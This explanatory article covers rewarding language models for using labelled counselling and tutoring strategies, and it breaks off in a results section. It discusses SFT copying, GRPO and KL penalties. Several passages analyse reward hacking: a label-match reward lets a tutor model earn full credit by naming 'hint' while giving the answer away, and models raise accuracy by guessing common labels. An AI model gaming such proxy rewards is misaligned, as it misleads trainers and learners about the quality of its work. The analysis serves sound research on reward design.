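# Rewarding language models for using labelled skills and strategies: control, copying and reward hacking

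## What are intervention labels, and how can a model be trained on them?

An intervention label is a tag from a fixed list that names the purpose of one turn in a conversation. When a counsellor says "You sound worn out by all this", the label might be "reflection of feelings"; when a teacher says "Look at the verb again", it might be "hint". Researchers in psychotherapy and education drew up these lists to study how people help and teach one another, and to give practitioners feedback. More recently, researchers have used the same labels to train language models, which are programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. They hope the labels can teach a model when to use each kind of intervention, as well as what it tends to sound like. Most of the experiments use small open models, with a few billion parameters, in emotional support, counselling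 and tutoring.

Suppose a learner of English writes to a tutor, "Yesterday I go to the cinema." The tutor could give a hint ("Look at your verb. When did this happen?"), point out the error without correcting it ("'Go' isn't right here"), or correct it ("Yesterday I went to the cinema"). These replies are all fluent, but they leave the learner different amounts of work. The tutor could also ignore the mistake and ask which film it was. The best choice depends on facts outside the sentence, such as the learner's level, the aim of the lesson, and whether two hints have already failed.

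### Three lists of labels

In research on emotional support, the usual list of labels comes from ESConv, a collection of text chats between a person in distress and a supporter. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, 2021) based it on the psychologist Clara Hill's helping-skills theory, which divides a helping conversation into exploration, insight and action. They replaced insight with comforting because reinterpreting someone's behaviour is difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. They took seven strategies from Hill's skills and added "Others" for everything else. The table gives all eight, with their shares of the 14,855 supporter messages in the first release.

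| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably with an open question | 20.9% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does something the other labels leave out | 18.1% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to the person's strengths and encourages them | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a way to change without dictating it | 15.6% |
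| Self-disclosure | Tells of a similar experience or a shared feeling | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | Puts the person's feelings into words | 7.8% |
| Information | Offers facts, resources or answers | 6.1% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Says the person's account back in shorter form | 5.9% |

The supporters were crowdworkers, and 425 of the 5,449 applicants passed a tutorial on the strategies. In a chat, the supporter picked a strategy and then wrote a message to fit it, so an ESConv label usually records what the writer intended. However, other supporters later reviewed the labels and revised some. Researchers call the label attached to the human reply the gold label, whether the writer chose it or an annotator added it afterwards.

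The first release contained 1,053 conversations, and the later version has 1,300, with 15,325 supporter turns. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) find in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* that 17.7% of those turns use two or more strategies. Most earlier systems, however, assume one strategy per turn.

ESConv also reflects the habits of the people who made it. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that its supporters were trained peers, not professional counsellors, and that self-disclosure is common in peer support but goes against professional norms. A model that learns to match ESConv's labels therefore learns to talk about itself roughly as often as those peers did.

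Labelling has an older and stricter tradition in motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for a change such as drinking less. Under the *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5* (Houck, Moyers and colleagues), a coder splits what the counsellor and client say in a recorded session into single thoughts and gives each one a behaviour code. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) describes a shorter scheme with ten codes for the counsellor: giving information, persuade, persuade with permission, question, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirm, seeking collaboration, emphasizing autonomy, and confront.

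The distinctions between labels are fine, and responses with different labels can use nearly the same words. If a client complains about a relative's third speeding ticket in three months, "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection because it adds little to what the client said, while "This is the last straw for you" is a complex reflection because it adds meaning. A counsellor who says cardiac rehabilitation is best for most people in the client's situation is giving information. Saying it is best "for you" is coded as persuade, or as persuade with permission if the counsellor also asks what the client makes of the idea.

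Some of the codes name behaviour that the method discourages, especially confronting the client, so anyone who turns this list into a reward must first decide which labels to reward. The number of labels per turn also matters. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a therapist's turn that would get the single label "reflection" in the style of the AnnoMI dataset, but three labels (affirm, give information, complex reflection) in the style of BiMISC.

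For the cinema example, the relevant labels come from *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which defines 13 tutor strategies and applies them to 260 real one-to-one English lessons held by text chat. A hint gives a clue and leaves the learner to revise, error flagging points to the faulty part without fully correcting it, and a correct response gives the answer without explanation. Other labels cover confirming an answer, offering a sentence with a blank to fill, asking the learner to try again, and encouragement. The label depends on what the reply accomplishes, not its wording, and one turn can have several labels.

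Two annotators who independently labelled 20 held-out contexts with the TACT strategies agreed 76% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71). A competent annotator would therefore sometimes choose a different label from the gold one. There is also no single agreed list of labels for tutoring. The *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (2026), for example, covers one-to-one tutoring in general and includes logistical moves as well as instruction and social-emotional support.

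Label frequencies can be very uneven. *Psy-Insight* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a set of English and Chinese counselling dialogues gathered from sources such as books and blogs. In it, 64% of the therapists' strategy labels are "question", so a program that always predicted "question" would match the gold label nearly two-thirds of the time without using the client's words.

### Two meanings of control

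Papers in this area often claim to offer "control" over a model's replies, which can mean either of two abilities. One is carrying out a requested strategy, such as hinting at the error in "Yesterday I go to the cinema" when told to hint. The other is choosing a suitable strategy based only on the conversation.

In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent selects motivational-interviewing codes, and therapist and client agents write utterances to match the requested codes. The therapist agent therefore never has to decide whether a reflection is appropriate.

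Liu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of choosing a strategy. They fine-tuned a chatbot to pick a strategy and then write a reply using it, and compared it with a version that drew strategies at random in the same overall proportions as ESConv. Both versions could carry out all eight strategies, so they differed mainly in when they used each one. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the version that chose for itself 56 times and the random one 36 times, with the rest ties. For comforting, the margin was narrower, 47 to 39, and not statistically significant. This may be because reassurance is seldom out of place. Human supporters in ESConv use comforting strategies at a fairly constant rate throughout a chat.

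Timing matters more in motivational interviewing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* that an evaluation must check when a skill appears and what it contains, as well as whether it appears. For example, a well-phrased question about a quit date still fails if it comes too soon. The paper's simulated smokers end the session if the counsellor keeps pressing for next steps before the smokers have voiced their mixed feelings about quitting.

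Most experiments that turn labels into rewards train the model to choose which label to use. The model must also do what the label says. If a tutor model chooses "hint" but then gives the answer, "Yesterday I went to the cinema", the student doesn't get to practise the past tense.

### Where a label can enter training

A label can be text that the model learns to predict. Liu and colleagues put a special token for the strategy in front of each supporter message, so that the model generates the label first and the reply after it. With $x$ for the conversation so far, $s$ for the strategy and $y$ for the reply, the probability of the whole output is

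$$P(s, y \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\,\prod_{i} P(y_i \mid x, s, y_{<i}).$$

The factor $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability of choosing strategy $s$, and the product over tokens is the probability of the reply given that strategy. Chen and colleagues extend the same idea to longer annotations. Their model writes an observation about the client, then some reasoning, then the therapist's reply.

A model can also take a label as input. When Liu and colleagues gave their stronger chatbot the gold strategy, it scored 17.90 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the human reply, compared with 15.43 for a model trained without labels. When the chatbot had to predict the strategy itself, as it would in deployment, it scored 15.46. Poor strategy choices may explain some of the drop, but part of it is an artefact of the metric, because a sensible question will share few words with a recorded reply that offers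 reassurance. People who chatted with the models preferred the strategy-predicting one to the one without labels by 51 to 34.

Finally, labels can be used in the reward, to help score the model's reply after it is written. Zhu, Dou and colleagues compare the strategies the model names with the gold ones. *MIThinker* (2026) similarly uses a reward for motivational interviewing that draws on the strategy label in a "thought" the model writes. Yang and colleagues use a language model as a judge, which reads a tutor model's reply together with the gold label and its definition. The tutor model doesn't name a strategy, and it never sees the gold label or the definition.

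A single study can combine these uses. Yang and colleagues leave the tutor's strategy out of the model's input, but in half of their fine-tuning examples the input includes the kind of move the learner has just made and whether it needs repair. At test time, they leave out this information about the learner too.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Training with label rewards nearly always starts from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the human reply token by token. For $N$ training examples, each with a conversation $c^{(i)}$ and a human reply $y^{(i)}$, the quantity to minimise is

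$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log P\big(y^{(i)}_j \mid y^{(i)}_{<j},\, c^{(i)}\big).$$

The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. Training makes small changes to the model's parameters so that the recorded tokens become more likely.

When the label is part of the text, it adds one term to this sum. Supporter messages in ESConv average about 20 words, so a single strategy token is roughly one term in twenty-one, and the model can lower its loss considerably by improving the wording alone. The loss also gives no credit for equally good alternatives. If the human tutor wrote "Look at your verb: when did this happen?", SFT raises the probability of that sentence. "Which tense goes with 'yesterday'?" is just as good a hint, but it becomes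 more likely only to the extent that it resembles the tutor's sentence. This leads to the worry about mechanical imitation, in which a model reproduces wording, templates or label frequencies without the decision that made them appropriate.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own replies instead of being trained to reproduce the recorded sentence. A reward function scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward can be anything computable from a reply, including its agreement with a label.

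The usual algorithm here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples several replies to the same context and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each reply then receives an advantage,

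$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$ and $G$ is the number of replies in the group.

Take the cinema sentence again, with "hint" as the gold label and a reward of 1 for a hint and 0 for anything else. The policy samples four replies:

- "Look at your verb: when did this happen?" earns 1.
- "Yesterday I went to the cinema" earns 0.
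- "You mean 'went'" earns 0.
- "Which tense goes with 'yesterday'?" earns 1.

The mean reward is 0.5, and each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of both hints, even though they share almost no words, and lowers that of both corrections.

If all four replies had been hints, or all four corrections, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from these rewards. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.) A policy that always corrects after SFT will not learn to hint from this reward, because it never samples a hint that could be rewarded. If hints are rare rather than absent, a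 larger group is more likely to contain one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the single hint has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO also removes the scale of the rewards, so 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the rewards come from a judge whose scores randomly vary by a tenth of a point, GRPO can give that noise as much weight as the difference between a hint and a correction.

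In the basic version of the method, every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage, so when a hint opens with a needless "Great question!", training reinforces the opening along with the hint.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes SFT and GRPO as two cases of one update, which changes the probability of a text in proportion to a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a human and the coefficient is always 1, so SFT has no direct way to mark a reply as wrong. In GRPO, the text comes from the policy and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative.

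### The KL penalty

A policy that chases a reward without restraint may wander into replies that score well and read badly. The standard brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it, and subtracts something from the reward when the policy has come to favour a reply much more than the reference does:

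$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the value of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.09 for a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. Small shifts add up over a long reply, so twenty tokens that are each one and a half times as likely as before give a penalty of about 0.32. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, which keeps the advantages simple, but it still pulls the model towards the reference.

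The penalty's strength varies a lot between experiments. Yang and colleagues use 0.02 for their English tutor, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* uses 0.001. A strong penalty preserves the fluency the model gained from SFT, but it also keeps the model close to its other SFT behaviour. If a tutor learned from its SFT transcripts to correct every error as soon as it appears, the penalty reduces its reward as it moves away from that habit.

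## Does supervised fine-tuning make a model copy its training samples?

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model copy its training samples, but how much it copies depends on the data, the prompts and the model. Copying also takes several forms, which need different tests. "Mechanical imitation" describes the problem but has no settled technical definition. Researchers write about memorisation, style imitation, preference bias and surface patterns, sometimes using one word for different things. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but its main experiments measure whether a model keeps following an old rule after the rule has changed.

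SFT is meant to make a model imitate its training data, so resemblance to that data is not a fault in itself. If a tutor model writes "Look at your verb" because the learner can probably find the mistake, it doesn't matter that a human tutor once wrote the same words. The imitation is mechanical if the model would have written them regardless of the learner's level or how many hints had already failed.

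| Form | Example in an English tutor | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reuse | Repeats a recorded tutor's sentence, with a detail from someone else's lesson | Similarity to the nearest training sample |
| Stock templates | Opens almost every turn with "Great effort!" and a question | Repetition and diversity scores across many replies |
| Overuse of common labels | Corrects nearly every error and almost never hints | Label frequencies, compared with those of human tutors |
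| A surface feature without its decision | Praises an answer that is wrong | New contexts in which the right decision changes |

### Why the training loss allows copying

*What Broke & Why* (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the path the expert took, but not why that path was good.

The arithmetic is harsher on good alternatives than one might expect. A language model gives every possible next token $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $P(k)$ that sum to one. The loss for one position changes with each score by

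$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = P(k) - \mathbb{1}[k = \text{recorded token}],$$

where the last term is 1 for the token the human wrote and 0 for all others. Take the cinema example, with a recorded hint that begins with "Look". The model gives "Look" a probability of 0.2, "Which" 0.3 and "Yesterday" 0.1. Training pushes the score of "Look" up in proportion to 0.8 and pushes "Which" down in proportion to 0.3, although "Which tense goes with 'yesterday'?" is an equally good hint. It pushes "Yesterday", the start of a plain correction, down by only 0.1. The better alternative gets the stronger push because the model found it more likely.

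Repeated training on a small dataset can make a model reproduce its samples verbatim. A long conversation seldom occurs twice, so the data usually contain only one reply to each context, and the loss on that reply reaches zero only when the model gives every token in it a probability of 1. Stock templates arise differently, when the same opener follows hundreds of different conversations and training on each one makes that opener more likely.

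The overuse of common labels starts when the model cannot tell contexts apart. A model that minimised its expected loss perfectly would use rare labels exactly as often as people do in each context. In ESConv, where questions are the most common strategy, a model that had learned nothing about timing would give each strategy its overall share as a probability in every context. If it drew strategies at random from those probabilities, it would reproduce the human proportions, but if it always took the most probable strategy, it would ask a question every time.

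Surface features are easy for a model to learn, but the decisions behind them can be harder. Suppose the tutors in a set of transcripts open with praise 90% of the time and withhold it only when the learner is wrong. A model that always gives praise a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33 on this choice. Training rewards the model only slightly for learning to check the learner's answer, because doing so can reduce the loss by at most that amount, while the wording of a twenty-token reply might add a loss of 40.

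### Measuring each form

The usual test for verbatim reuse is to find the training sample nearest to each output, and the result depends heavily on what "nearest" means. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 13B, a model with public training data, with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. They let it write whatever came next and searched the training data for matches. One of their measures counts the character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

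$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}.$$

Almost nothing counted as memorised when similarity was measured by edits between strings, with the customary cut-off of 0.9. The paper then compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with a cut-off of 0.95. In one example, the model had reproduced a training question about $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$, with the same answer and much the same working but different wrong options. The similarity between the two questions was 0.70 by edits and 0.99 by embeddings. The paper conservatively estimates that string matching undercounts such cases by a factor of ten.

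The prompt in this experiment was meant to draw out training data, so the result doesn't measure how often a tutor model would reuse a recorded reply during a lesson. Also, a short tutoring turn such as "What tense do we need here?" will closely resemble some training sample even if the model didn't copy it. A fair test would need a baseline, such as how closely new replies by human tutors resemble the same training samples.

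A search of the training set would also miss copying from the conversation itself. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) reports that the lab's fine-tuned role-playing model occasionally repeated earlier dialogue word for word. The lab measures repetition by comparing each sentence of a new reply with each sentence of the character's earlier replies. For each comparison, it divides the number of distinct pairs of adjacent text characters found in both sentences by the number found in either. A value above 0.4 for any two sentences counts as repetition.

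A common measure of templated writing is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It falls when a tutor begins a hundred replies with the same phrase. The fine-tuned Socratic tutor in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) often used the same few openers, such as "That's great to hear!" The researchers read transcripts informally, found the tutor formulaic, and chose not to deploy it.

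Word counts can miss a template that consists of a sequence of tactics. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled the tactics in replies to people seeking support and searched for recurring sequences. One opening pattern paraphrases the person's account and validates their feelings, in either order and any number of times, before moving to advice, information or more paraphrase. In the first of two studies, this pattern matched 88% to 92% of the replies from each of three models, compared with 61% of human replies. A longer template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and covered most of the text in them. Readers still rated the models' replies as more empathic, at about 4.2 on average compared with 3.7 for human replies. A reader who sees one reply at a time is unlikely to notice that many replies share the same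 structure.

However, the study tested general-purpose chatbots and did not compare them before and after SFT. It shows how to find a template, but not which stage of training produced it.

Label frequencies give more direct evidence about fine-tuning. *DecoupledESC* (2025) compares the strategies Qwen and Llama models use in emotional-support conversations with those human supporters use. The models overused certain strategies both before and after SFT on such conversations, and the bias was stable across four random subsets of the test data. At least some of the bias therefore existed before SFT, and SFT did not remove it. The paper attributes this failure to training only on good replies, without any examples marked as bad.

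Matching the human frequencies would not be enough either. Liu and colleagues' random-strategy chatbot matched them by design but still did worse than the version that chose its own strategies.

The last form, copying a surface feature without the decision behind it, is the hardest to measure because the feature is often right. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes models that play the student. When a tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes" and the fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you". A prompted model without fine-tuning wrote a punctuated sentence that named its choice. Fine-tuning brought the style closer to the real student's, but the fine-tuned models tended to write very short replies and seldom made the typing errors that real students make.

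The evidence is mixed on whether copying also leads models to praise wrong answers. The fine-tuned tutor in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* affirmed 40 incorrect statements by students, but it had the lowest rate per thousand words of the tutors compared. Another tutor model, SocraticLM, affirmed 83. Some of these errors may come from copying acknowledgements in the training samples, but we can't tell from the count alone whether a model copied an acknowledgement or failed to spot the mistake.

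Earlier research had found the split between style and substance in general-purpose models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its fluent, confident style but gave wrong answers. More imitation data brought their style closer to ChatGPT's. On one narrow question-answering task, targeted data also closed much of the gap in accuracy. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) finds, by analysing individual tokens, that a light form of fine-tuning mainly changes style words such as "typically" and reply openers such as "However".

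### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The slogan comes from the paper by Chu and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but count as 11, 12 and 13 when the model is tested on a new rule. In the navigation task V-IRL, the model is trained to give compass directions such as "northeast" and then tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task has a text version and a version with images.

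All runs began from a model already trained with some SFT. The researchers then used equal amounts of computation for either more SFT or reinforcement learning with PPO that rewarded correct outcomes. The table gives accuracy under the new rules, measured as the share of games solved in GeneralPoints and the share of correct steps in V-IRL.

| Task under a new rule | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
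|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Performance collapsed under SFT, especially in text navigation. The gains from reinforcement learning in the card game were much smaller than these losses, and they depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. With the same computation, the gain in the text version of the game was 0.48 percentage points with one checking step and 5.99 with ten.

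The paper doesn't recommend skipping SFT. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model failed because the model's output rambled and the program could not extract answers to score. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance on new rules after too much SFT.

#### Fixed prompts

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure and examined what the model did instead of following the new rule. The experiments used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts replaced these names with numbers, letters or symbols. After SFT on answers alone, a Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the familiar names and none with the new ones.

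The researchers then built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the new names but only the old ones worked. The same model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied during training.

Varying the training prompts, so that each example assigned random words to the four moves, raised success under the three new naming schemes to between 84% and 92% and reduced success on the fake test to zero. A model trained with GRPO after a brief SFT stage had a success rate of 55% to 76% under the new names. Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed examples containing written reasoning. Combining varied prompts with written reasoning raised success under new names to at least 97%, and success on the hardest puzzles to 40%, compared with 10% for GRPO.

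This is strong evidence that the SFT loss alone does not explain the failure. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the examples with reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. They had also discarded the model's incorrect answers.

#### How much data each method gets

SFT and reinforcement learning usually use very different amounts of data. In the mathematics experiments in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GRPO sampled eight answers to each problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct answer. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer per problem matched GRPO in mathematics but scored lower on the other tasks.

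The researchers then used SFT on as many correct answers to each problem as GRPO had produced, about 39,000 in all, and the gap nearly closed. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number GRPO had sampled, closed it completely. Even if SFT copies its samples, incorrect answers could help, because a wrong final answer may follow several sound steps. The best mixture, with 90% of its answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, generalised better than GRPO.

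Larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods, and the researchers credit these with much of the improvement. The same may apply to labelled strategies in dialogue. A dialogue dataset normally holds one human reply to each context, so a model may see few examples of a rare strategy and no alternative to the recorded wording. However, most of the successful SFT data again came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

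#### Training length, data quality and model size

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some reported failures to generalise came from stopping training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, performance on several other tasks had barely improved or had fallen. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test. Clear signs of overfitting appeared mainly when the researchers doubled the number of passes and kept the learning rate high throughout.

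The quality of the training data also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions to the same problems, which varied in quality, lowered the model's scores to 38.4% in science and 20.4% in programming.

The effect of model size is the finding most clearly relevant to counselling and tutoring models, which are often small. With identical data and training, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter one improved marginally or got worse. The smaller models also kept writing long answers. Ren and colleagues think they were imitating the length of good reasoning without its useful steps, though length is only a rough sign of what a model has learned. SFT did better than GRPO on the five reasoning tests in their comparison, but they caution against generalising because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward.

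Models can still memorise training data under reinforcement learning, even where it generalises better. Barbero and colleagues recovered exact training questions from a model trained with PPO. Some questions had become about a million times more likely than under the base model.

### How far this applies to counselling and tutoring

The percentages above cannot predict how often a counselling model will choose the wrong strategy after SFT, because they come from games and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a new rule makes the old answer definitely wrong. A counselling turn has many acceptable replies, and competent annotators disagree about labels.

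The frozen-prompt result suggests testing whether a tutoring model's choice of move changes with the prompt, the learner's level or the number of failed hints. If every training example tells the model to be a helpful English tutor, and the recorded tutors mostly correct errors, the model may keep correcting them even when a new prompt asks only for hints. Lin and colleagues did not test open-ended writing.

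Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) state in *CATCH* that counselling models trained on dialogues without the reasons for each reply tend to imitate surface patterns instead of grasping the therapeutic logic. They did not measure copying. Their evidence is an experiment with 233 synthetic single-session therapy dialogues. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with and without a written rationale before each of the counsellor's replies, and GPT-4o scored the models' conversations with simulated clients.

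| Qwen3-8B | Goal orientation | Resource activation | Interpersonal effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.85 | 3.98 | 5.43 |
| SFT on dialogues only | 4.16 | 5.09 | 4.83 |
| SFT on dialogues with rationales | 4.30 | 5.29 | 5.10 |

Most of the gain in therapy-specific skills came from the dialogues, and the rationales added a little more. SFT on the dialogues alone lowered the model's interpersonal effectiveness score by 0.6 points, and adding the rationales recovered slightly under half of that loss. The drop would fit a model that had learned the stages of the therapy and applied them stiffly, but the scores can't confirm this. GPT-4o, which scored the replies, had also written the training dialogues, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. Other language-model agents wrote the rationales for replies that already existed, with a check that the two agreed,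 so the rationales don't record how the replies were chosen.

Tutoring studies offer some evidence that SFT teaches more than phrasing. For *GeoDial* (2026), two researchers compared a geometry tutor's replies to 100 random test examples before and after fine-tuning. The original model often gave long explanations, while the fine-tuned one more often made concise teaching moves that suited the conversation. However, *GeoDial* still lists template-like writing among the unsolved problems.

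In *ConvoLearn* (2026), 31 certified teachers rated dialogues that began from questions absent from the training data. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B averaged 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.82 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The fine-tuned model had evidently not just stored answers to its training questions. But the teachers did not rate Mistral-7B without fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from their scores how much SFT contributed.

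*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (2025) found that both SFT and ordinary GRPO made models better at selecting the gold strategy on emotional-support data, but also more biased towards certain strategies. Both effects can occur together because a model that is unsure which strategy the context calls for can improve its accuracy by guessing a common label. Reinforcement learning keeps that incentive if the reward still favours the label most likely to match.

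## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for naming the right strategy?

In most experiments, the model learns to name the right strategy a little more often. The reward doesn't depend on the reply, and hardly anyone has checked whether the model's replies then carry out that strategy.

With a label-match reward, the model must write the name of a strategy before its reply. A program extracts the name, compares it with the gold label and ignores the reply. Suppose the gold label for the earlier sentence "Yesterday I go to the cinema" is "hint". A tutor model that writes "hint" and then "Look at your verb: when did this happen?" earns a reward of 1. A model that writes "hint" and then "Yesterday I went to the cinema" also earns 1, although it has given the answer away.

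Comparing two labels takes almost no compute and needs no second model. The score doesn't vary randomly between runs, as a judge model's might, and fluent or flattering wording can't raise it.

### Scoring a list of strategies

The simplest reward is all or nothing. *CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave an emotional-support model a reward of 1 if its output had the right format, its written reasoning had four required parts in order, and the strategy in its plan matched the gold label. Any other output earned 0.

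This rule gives no partial credit when a supporter uses several strategies in one turn. Zhu, Dou and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, therefore compared lists of strategies. They used the Levenshtein ratio, which can also detect copied text, but counted changes to whole labels instead of characters. To calculate the reward, they divided the number of labels to insert, delete or replace by the length of the longer list, then subtracted the result from 1. Suppose the human supporter first affirmed the person's strengths and then asked a question.

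| Strategies the model names | Edits needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation, question | 0 | 1 |
| Affirmation, question, suggestion | 1 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Question | 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Question, affirmation | 2 | 1 − 2/2 = 0 |

In the last row, a model that names both strategies in the wrong order earns less than one that leaves a strategy out. Order can matter in a supportive message, but it's hard to see why getting it wrong should be worse than leaving out the reassurance.

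When the reference contains only one strategy, the ratio does not encourage a model to hedge by naming two. If the model thinks two strategies have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $p_1 \ge p_2$, naming only the more likely one earns $p_1$ on average. Naming both earns $(p_1 + p_2)/2$, which is never more than $p_1$.

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of having the model write a turn. In the All-in-One method, the model writes all of the turn's strategies and their text in one pass, and its reward is the ratio above. In the One-by-One method, it writes one strategy and its text at a time, followed by a flag that says whether to continue. A correct flag adds 1 to the reward. Under both methods, output in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.

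The flag is easy to get right, because "stop" is correct for about 84% of steps (the 10,679 training turns break down into 12,759 steps). This matters less than it might seem to, because GRPO compares outputs for the same context, and a point that they all earn cancels out of the advantages.

### Which parts of the output the reward can change

Because the reply shares the output's advantage, one might expect the reward to strengthen good replies along with good names, but it doesn't do so in any systematic way. Suppose the model writes one name $s$ and then one reply $y$. The advantage $A$ depends on the name only, so the average push on the wording of the reply is

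$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[A(s)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x, s)\big] = A(s)\,\nabla \sum_{y} P(y \mid x, s) = 0.$$

The sum is over all possible replies. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum never changes. When the model writes "You mean 'went'" after the name "hint", training is as likely to reinforce that reply as it would be to reinforce a real hint.

In real training runs, the wording of replies shifts partly by chance because the number of samples is limited. Learning to name strategies can also change the wording, because the same parameters produce both names and replies. Some versions of GRPO divide each output's contribution by its length, which can favour shorter or longer replies. None of these effects teaches a model to give better hints. The reward can teach it when to announce a hint and can improve any reasoning that comes before the name, but the ability to write the hint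 has to come from supervised fine-tuning.

### Results in emotional support

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ESConv. Before each answer, their best models write short notes on the person's situation, beliefs and emotions, and then a support plan. Four larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training examples of these notes. They were given the human reply and its labels, so the notes explain a choice the human had already made.

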